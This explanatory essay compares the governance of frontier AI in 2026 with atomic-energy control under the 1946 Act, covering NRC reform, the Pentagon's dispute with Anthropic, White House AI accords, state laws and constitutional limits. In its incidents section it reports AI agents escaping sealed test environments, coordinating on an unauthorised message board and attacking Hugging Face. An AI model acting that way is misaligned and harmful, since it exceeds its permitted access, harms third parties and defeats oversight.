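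The new regulator could still miss safety problems. On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused about half the reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The containment held, and later studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. But similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, and nobody had collected and shared the information. Separating regulation from promotion had removed one reason to overlook such problems, but the regulator also needed a way to find them. After the accident, the NRC tightened operator training, set up an office to study operating data and stationed at least two inspectors at every site.

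### The 2025 order

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. In the order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), he pointed out that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but that only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC, which he said guarded against remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of doing without nuclear power, including pollution from other fuels. He wanted to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

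The figures are weaker evidence against the NRC than they appear. Utilities stopped ordering plants after 1978, and in the nine years after August 1980 the NRC gave more than 40 reactors full-power licences. High construction costs and public opposition after Three Mile Island discouraged new orders, and slow, expensive licensing may well have done so too. Congress had also supported the complaint about delay in 2024, when it told the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily.

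The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether to extend an old one's licence. It called for staff cuts, although licensing teams could grow. It also directed the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to its size. Trump wrote that the NRC should have been "efficiently promoting" safe nuclear energy, but Congress had taken the job of promotion away from the regulator in 1974.

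### Who can dismiss the regulators

In June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic appointee to the NRC whose term ran until 2029. Soon afterwards, an official the administration had placed at the agency reportedly said he expected it to "rubberstamp" reactor designs the Department of Energy had approved. Former commissioners and members of Congress warned that politics would override safety.

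Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that many people on both sides misunderstand the NRC. He thinks it has never been wholly independent of the rest of the government and need not be, but that it must be independent of the nuclear industry and have the authority and staff to do its job. This distinction is useful, but the Fermi permit shows its limits, because the pressure on the commissioners in 1956 came largely from their own policy and from Congress.

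The Supreme Court went much further on 29 June 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Congress had limited their removal to the same three grounds it used in the 1946 Act. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the Court left room for an exception only for agencies that exercise no executive power. An agency that licenses reactors would be unlikely to qualify.

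Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to him, so that he can answer to the voters. Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC in her dissent as one of the agencies that Congress had wanted to shield from party politics. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) also quotes the Harvard law professor Jody Freeman, who expects energy regulators to yield more readily to the White House. Her colleague Ari Peskoe notes that the ruling does not expressly end protection from dismissal for members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A dismissed commissioner could still sue, though the chances of winning now look poor.

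### Faster licences and fewer reviews

By May 2026 the NRC credited the order with several achievements. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) lists the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, for TerraPower's plant in Wyoming, and the first approval to restart a reactor being decommissioned, at Palisades in Michigan. The NRC had also taken less than 12 months to extend one plant's licence. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, called the work the most comprehensive redesign of the system in nearly 50 years.

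Several new rules followed:

- In March the NRC finished a set of rules for advanced reactors. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, points out that it dropped a proposed requirement to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". The NRC said its general radiation standards were sufficient.
- In October it let companies reuse safety data from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments had tested.
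- In November it published deadlines of 18, 12 or 6 months for contested hearings, depending on their complexity. Hearings will start before the staff finish their technical review. After public comments, the NRC dropped a plan to stop people who are not lawyers from representing organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

The October rule led to the clearest dispute over civilian oversight. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, described the old route as slow and expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York were sceptical. Opponents objected that military data might be classified, in which case the public could not examine the evidence for a civilian reactor's safety. The NRC answered that it would still review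 every application independently and that its safety standards had not changed.

Whether the NRC can do so depends partly on its staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs.

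On 17 November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had warned about the Fermi reactor and later about containment. The committee will no longer automatically review applications to extend licences. It will also lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its right to propose new rules and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the estimated total saving at $16.1 million. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, which lets members concentrate on new designs. But in the 1960s the committee helped discover a danger that the Commission had not asked it to look for, and the new rule will give it fewer opportunities to do that. The change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

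## Who controls frontier AI in the United States now?

In December 2026 an American company can train and release a frontier AI model without any federal permission comparable to the permit it would have needed from the Commission in 1956 to build a reactor. The developers own the technology and make most of the decisions about it. The federal government influences them by buying their products, controlling chip exports, and applying political pressure.

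### Who owns the models and decides to release them

The most valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it consists of after training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The companies that train the leading American models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, own the weights. Some publish the weights of certain models and then cannot control who uses them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now has public shareholders. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

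Private companies also own the compute, meaning the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Nvidia designs most of the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the largest data centres and rent capacity to other developers, so a developer without its own data centres may depend on a competitor.

The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips companies may sell abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though none had shipped by then. In November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. These controls affect which other countries can build frontier AI, but they do not restrict what American developers may train at home.

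A president can also apply pressure that no statute provides for. Lau and colleagues recount that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, during a scandal that had raised national security concerns, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly.

Developers decide when to train a model and who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that was particularly good at finding weaknesses in software. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the company briefed senior officials before letting outsiders use Mythos. Anthropic then announced a programme to deploy the model for defensive cybersecurity, and later gave government partners access.

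Nobody has a general duty to inspect frontier models for the public. Developers test their own models and choose which outsiders may examine them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, has tested some models under voluntary agreements. The armed forces have more leverage over the models they buy. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude before military users get it, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests.

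No federal agency has a general power to halt the training or release of a model. Officials can refuse to buy a model, or sue a developer that breaks ordinary laws. In 2026 the administration tried to use its power as a buyer much more aggressively against Anthropic.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By July 2025 Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

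In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts of contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that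 gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. It was hard to reconcile the claim that Claude was a danger with the claim that the department needed it.

Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

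Agencies began to comply immediately, including two that had inherited parts of the Atomic Energy Commission's work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude on 28 February. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Negotiations continued but did not produce an agreement. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation letter, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

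### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The California suit concerned section 3252 of the military code, which Congress enacted in 2010 to address the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, and the Justice Department gave notice of appeal on 2 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

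Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond first. She also held that the designation went beyond the statute. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that the company had no access to a model once the military was running it.

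National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the judge made her injunction permanent and refused even a short stay. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers by telling agencies to stop using its products.

Government lawyers had already retreated from Hegseth's broadest claim. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

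The second lawsuit, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict. It weighed that conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

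On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

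The two rulings are legally compatible because they apply different statutes, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in California. They are harder to reconcile on the facts. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. But Lin had found that Claude cannot be patched like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon can test before use.

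A buyer might still reasonably worry that the next version of Claude would refuse to do something the buyer needed, which is a good reason to find another supplier. Whether that worry also justifies barring contractors from using Claude depends on how deeply they have built it into products the military relies on. The department did not explain in its memorandum which milder measures it had considered.

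Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

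For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies may use it. But Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Lin also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos by about April.

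### Who should set limits on military use?

The government argues that elected officials should decide how the country fights. Congress and the courts determine what is lawful, the president commands the armed forces, and a company's executives answer to neither soldiers nor voters. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The government's argument could hold even if Anthropic is right about surveillance and autonomous weapons, because another company might withhold its model for commercial or political reasons, and a military that depended on it might have no quick replacement.

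Commanders also have a practical need to know in advance that their equipment will do what they ask, a point that resembles General Nichols's case in 1948 for a single chain of command. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department's suppliers include weapons developers, so a model they could not use for weapons development was a risk to the supply chain. But the restrictions he described were much wider than the two Anthropic had insisted on in the negotiations.

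Anthropic did not claim the right to direct military operations. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, because the company had trained and tested Claude and did not think it reliable enough to kill people without human supervision. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was never written to address, so a lawful use could still be a serious abuse. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

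A condition of sale may not amount to a veto, since a buyer that knows the condition beforehand can refuse the contract. The Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic in 2025 despite the company's terms. The distinction becomes less clear once forces are using the product in a war. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to obtain an exception. If his account is right, the offer made the terms more flexible but also gave the company a part in urgent military decisions.

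The phrase "all lawful uses" has a weakness, because the executive branch writes some of the rules that determine what is lawful. For example, the Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons have long been in a departmental directive, which a secretary can change without asking Congress. The government's position is therefore strongest where Congress has made a decision. Congress had given little specific guidance on these two uses, and Anthropic's contract partly filled the gap.

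Hegseth, Michael and Trump were arguing with a private company over limits on the executive branch, most of which Congress had not set. Because all three are civilians, the dispute was not about civilian control in the sense McMahon fought for.

### What the White House has built

Trump has created several arrangements for frontier AI without a new law. In June 2026 he issued an executive order on early government access to new models. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can bind a private company only where Congress or the Constitution has given the president that power. The Supreme Court established this in 1952, when it struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War.

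On 29 September the White House unveiled another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an agreement with the industry called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

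The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor could find things that a company's own staff had missed or hidden. But the Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding".

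On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and a senior Pentagon official is among its vice chairs. It has 120 days to produce a report, which would put the deadline around the beginning of February 2027.

Clayton is a civilian, but his office coordinates the intelligence agencies, and much of its work is secret. The Pentagon also has a direct interest in the Force's recommendations, since it buys AI models and is still fighting one of their makers in court. Congress created Clayton's office in 2004 but has not passed a law establishing the Force, so a president could presumably dissolve the Force as easily as Trump set it up.

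| Instrument | Basis | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | Statutes of 2010 and 2018 | Can exclude its products from defence work |
| Chip export controls | Statute | Can block sales abroad |
| Defense Production Act | Statute of 1950 | Can put government orders first; Hegseth's threat to override usage terms is untested |
| June 2026 order on early access | Executive order | None beyond what existing law allows |
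| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | None that a court can enforce |
| Super Intelligence Force | President's decision | None of its own |

The government's statutory powers deal with buying, selling and producing for national defence. Its newer instruments address model safety more directly, but they depend on the companies' cooperation and the president's continued interest.

### State law and the new Congress

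The states have gone further than Congress in placing legal duties on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

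New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. Both give outsiders more information, but a company can comply with them and still release a dangerous model.

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Lau and colleagues put the House majority at 259 to 173 or more and the Senate majority at 56 to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates. The incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and the administration's chip policy, and will be able to subpoena witnesses and documents.

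Passing laws will be harder. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Democratic leaders have not decided whether a special committee should handle AI, because some incoming chairs want to keep the subject for their own committees. The states may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

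## How does frontier AI differ from the atom of 1946?

Frontier AI meets few of the conditions that the 1946 Act depended on, which Congress had not created. When the Act passed, the government already owned the plants and could count the fissile material, no other country had an atomic bomb, and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the technology could do.

### Who paid and who owns

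The Manhattan Project was funded entirely with public money. When Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, he put the project's cost at $2 billion, roughly $35 billion in today's money. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study that favours restricting dangerous models, reports that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. In November 2026, a single company, Anthropic, raised more than twice the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost by selling shares.

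Mint, an Indian newspaper, considers the government's role the crucial difference, because the government started the atomic project, oversaw it, understood the science and later controlled the technology. This slightly overstates the contrast, since private contractors ran the plants, but they never owned the plants or the plutonium. Congress in 1946 was therefore mostly moving property from one part of the government to another, with few owners to pay or persuade. Today, most people with a comparable understanding of frontier models work for the companies that build them.

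Private ownership also determines who makes the biggest decisions. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons with a chief executive's power to release a model that could eventually harm millions. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse unlawful orders, although she admits these safeguards may not work well in practice. Chief executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors.

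### Material that officials can count

The Commission controlled atomic energy largely by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. Nobody could build a bomb without one of them, and producing either took enormous plants. Missing material also left a shortfall in the accounts, as at the Argonne laboratory.

Computer chips are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates their production, using machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe this supply chain in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), but they still think chips are a poor substitute for plutonium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more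 out of weaker hardware.

Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that chips give governments a means of controlling AI that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers (summarised in Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). They concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because chips are not radioactive. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful. He thinks that if inspectors concentrate on hardware, verifying an AI agreement might become no harder than problems that nuclear arms control has already handled.

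Model weights are much harder to control than a nuclear capsule. The Commission could lock up a capsule because it could be in only one place. A thief who copies a file of weights leaves the original behind, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A developer who publishes weights cannot recall them. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it, so a government that counted every chip used in training could still lose control of the model.

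### What the technology is for

In 1946 atomic energy had few uses: bombs, research, medical isotopes and, perhaps one day, electricity. One commission could plausibly oversee them all. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power still supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry. They prefer to rely on standards bodies and on the agencies that already regulate medicines, aircraft and bank loans.

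A single agency that owned or licensed all AI would end up supervising hospitals, banks and schoolwork, which is a strong argument against creating one. The argument is weaker against an agency concerned only with the most capable models, because few companies make them. A medical regulator normally encounters a model only when someone wants to use it in medicine, and no federal agency has authority to restrict the model before then.

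The line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology was also less obvious than it now seems. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, Röhrlich argues that nature set no hard line. A historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, she writes that most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons have been about where the line lies. Congress moved it too, putting data on atomic power in the same secret class as bomb designs in 1946 and letting private companies see much of that data eight years later.

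### Speed and foreign rivals

The 1946 system relied on yearly decisions, half-yearly reports and a 90-day wait before commercial licensing. This was fast enough because the government controlled the pace. The stockpile grew from 13 weapons to more than 12,000 in twelve years, but only as presidents approved the production.

AI companies set their own pace and release new models several times a year, so a regulator using ordinary procedures would struggle to keep up. Mark and Scher calculate that a major rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 180 days in public comment and another 90 days in a final review. An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions needs separate approval, which can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these procedures. But public comment also lets outsiders object, and the Commission's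 statements about fallout show what an agency may do when few outsiders can check its work.

Congress could argue about the atom for ten months in 1945 and 1946 because nobody else had a bomb. After the Soviet test of 1949, the fear of falling behind pushed Truman towards the hydrogen bomb and strengthened the military's case for custody. American AI developers already have foreign competitors, including Chinese companies such as DeepSeek that publish the weights of capable models. In this respect the position in 2026 is closer to 1950 than to 1946. American secrecy protects less if a Chinese laboratory may publish the same result, and opponents of any proposed delay argue that China will use the time.

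Horowitz and Kahn weaken this objection by arguing that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees, so a country with the second-best model still gets most of the benefit. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they consider this unproven. Much of the argument for racing depends on whether they are right.

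### Hiroshima and the AI incidents

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people. AI has had no comparable event. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian version of an essay from the American magazine, mentions reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their advanced models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The essay argues that these incidents are too remote from most people's lives, and have done too little damage, to create lasting political pressure for oversight.

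The most serious incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to War on the Rocks, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. They then escaped their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the test, to get information they needed for it. The attack did not physically hurt anyone.

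Critics may exaggerate how much the lack of an AI catastrophe matters politically. AI mattered to many voters in November 2026, although some may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since governments took more than a decade to set up the first international nuclear authority. In Washington, the shock persuaded nearly everyone that the government should control the atom, but a spy scandal had more influence on the secrecy rules.

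It may also be wrong to expect a sudden catastrophe from AI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the same all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous.

### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", usually the market price. The 1946 Act also promised just compensation, but this cost the government little because it already owned nearly everything except some patents and ore.

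Seizing a data centre or its chips would clearly be a taking. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the takings rule to raisins that growers had to hand over under a federal marketing scheme, so the rule protects movable goods as well as land. Weights are a harder case. A developer could argue that its weights are a trade secret, and the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. But if officials took a copy of the weights and kept it secret, the company could still sell access to the model, and a court might struggle to identify what the company had lost.

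Regulation is much cheaper for the government because owners who sue for compensation usually lose. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts consider the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the kind of action the government took. In *Monsanto*, the Court also found no taking where the company had submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, knowing how the government would use them. Congress might attach similar conditions to an AI licence. *Horne* leaves some doubt about this, because the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the growers' crop.

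A government monopoly on frontier AI, like that of 1946 on atomic energy, would be extremely expensive because the owners of every leading developer could demand the market price as compensation. Compensation would be a much smaller obstacle to licences and inspections.

### Secrecy and the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are particularly hostile to prior restraint, an order that stops people from publishing in advance. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of an AI model counts as speech. Mark and Scher predict different answers for different parts of the technology:

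- **Research papers and training algorithms** probably have protection, because people read and discuss them. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that he needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. The courts treated his source code, which programmers read, as speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to code that only machines read. The ruling does not bind other courts.
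- **Weights** are more like machine code. They consist of billions or trillions of numbers that nobody uses to explain an idea to anyone else, so they probably have no protection.
- **Outputs** probably have protection as the speech of the person using the model, although the model itself has no right to speak.

The government's burden of proof also depends on what it tries to stop. To keep a researcher from publishing a paper, it would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case and show that the paper would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation.

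A requirement to get a licence before releasing a model would be easier to defend, provided that the law set clear standards, required prompt decisions, allowed appeals to a court and made the government justify each refusal. If a rule singled out certain content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher are encouraged by *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching two designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States.

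### Atomic secrecy as a model for AI research

Mark and Scher argue that the Restricted Data category is an administrative precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, because it covers private and university work and lets an agency decide what to release. The precedent also includes a way to reduce secrecy over time. In 1954 Congress relaxed the test for release, so that officials no longer had to rule out any harm to national defence and only had to find that publication posed no "undue risk".

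Only Congress could create such a system for AI. The Supreme Court now expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a major economic or political question. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The Defense Production Act would not provide the necessary authority, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for defence. Its rule against hoarding scarce materials might apply to chips, but hardly to model weights, which people can copy at will.

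Mark and Scher concede the main constitutional objection, which is that a secrecy order on AI research would have to pass the Pentagon Papers test. The only court to uphold an order against publishing Restricted Data was the trial court in the *Progressive* case, which was dealing with a weapon whose effects everyone knew. The government would be basing its request for an order against AI research on a prediction of harm. The Hugging Face attack gives it some evidence, but breaking into a company's computers falls far short of irreparable damage to the nation.

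Much of the physics behind the bomb was public before the war, and bombs stayed rare mainly because fissionable material was scarce. AI has no equally effective barrier, so controlling it would depend more on secrecy. Leaks also spread further now. In 2023, secret military documents circulated in online chat rooms before the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, who later pleaded guilty. Prosecutors rarely use the Atomic Energy Act's own penalties, partly because a trial can expose more secrets. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008, had passed on about 150 documents, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but the government charged him with espionage.

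Congress would also have trouble deciding which AI research to keep secret. In 1946 it could define atomic secrets by referring to weapons and fissionable material, but a method that improves the training of a dangerous model may improve the training of any other.

Voluntary secrecy has a more encouraging history. In 1940 Szilard and other physicists held back several papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Even so, Katja Grace, in a study that Hatz reviews, rates Szilard's secrecy campaign as a limited or ambiguous success at best. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Hatz also reviews, concludes from Soviet spying at Los Alamos that a leading AI project would lose its key ideas to rivals even with wartime security.

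### Does atomic law already cover AI models?

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government may not need a new law for nuclear secrets. If Morland's article could count as Restricted Data, a model that assembled a working bomb design from public sources might also be communicating Restricted Data, and the energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could use a subpoena to examine the model.

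If a developer published the weights of such a model and users could retrieve the design from them, the weights themselves might be secret from the moment of training. If the company instead kept the weights and filtered the answers, perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer intended harm or had reason to expect it, but Zhang and Henderson think the developer's own words could be enough. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that frontier models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. Unfortunately, a company that studied the danger and warned the public would then be easier to prosecute than one that said nothing.

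The comparison with Morland is also strained. The judge could read the article the magazine planned to print, but a developer cannot list everything its model might produce. The law would in any case cover only nuclear information, and many current fears about AI concern biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Zhang and Henderson also suggest that federal atomic law may override state laws on the same risks. Their example is California's SB 1047, which would have made AI developers liable for mass casualties had the governor not vetoed it in 2024. But in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not stop a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, so federal law may be less likely to override state liability rules than Zhang and Henderson suggest.

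Zhang and Henderson themselves have doubts about restricting information. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. They write that if ordinary people will soon have models that can do the same, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps, which in the nuclear case presumably means guarding the plutonium.

### The research on the analogy

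Hatz searched two academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the wider web for English-language articles, preprints and reports that drew on nuclear history or policy for lessons on governing AI. She excluded works that barely discussed a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to military AI. She then added works from reference lists, for a total of 43, and sorted them into four groups: the early years of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

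Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence from it and learn from past failures. One such failure was the American plan of 1946 for international control, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

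The finding is reasonable, but her selection favoured it, because an author who had considered the analogy and dismissed it in general terms would probably not have qualified. The domestic studies she describes also deal mainly with reactor safety, liability and accident reporting, and contain little about the powers Congress gave the Commission in 1946.

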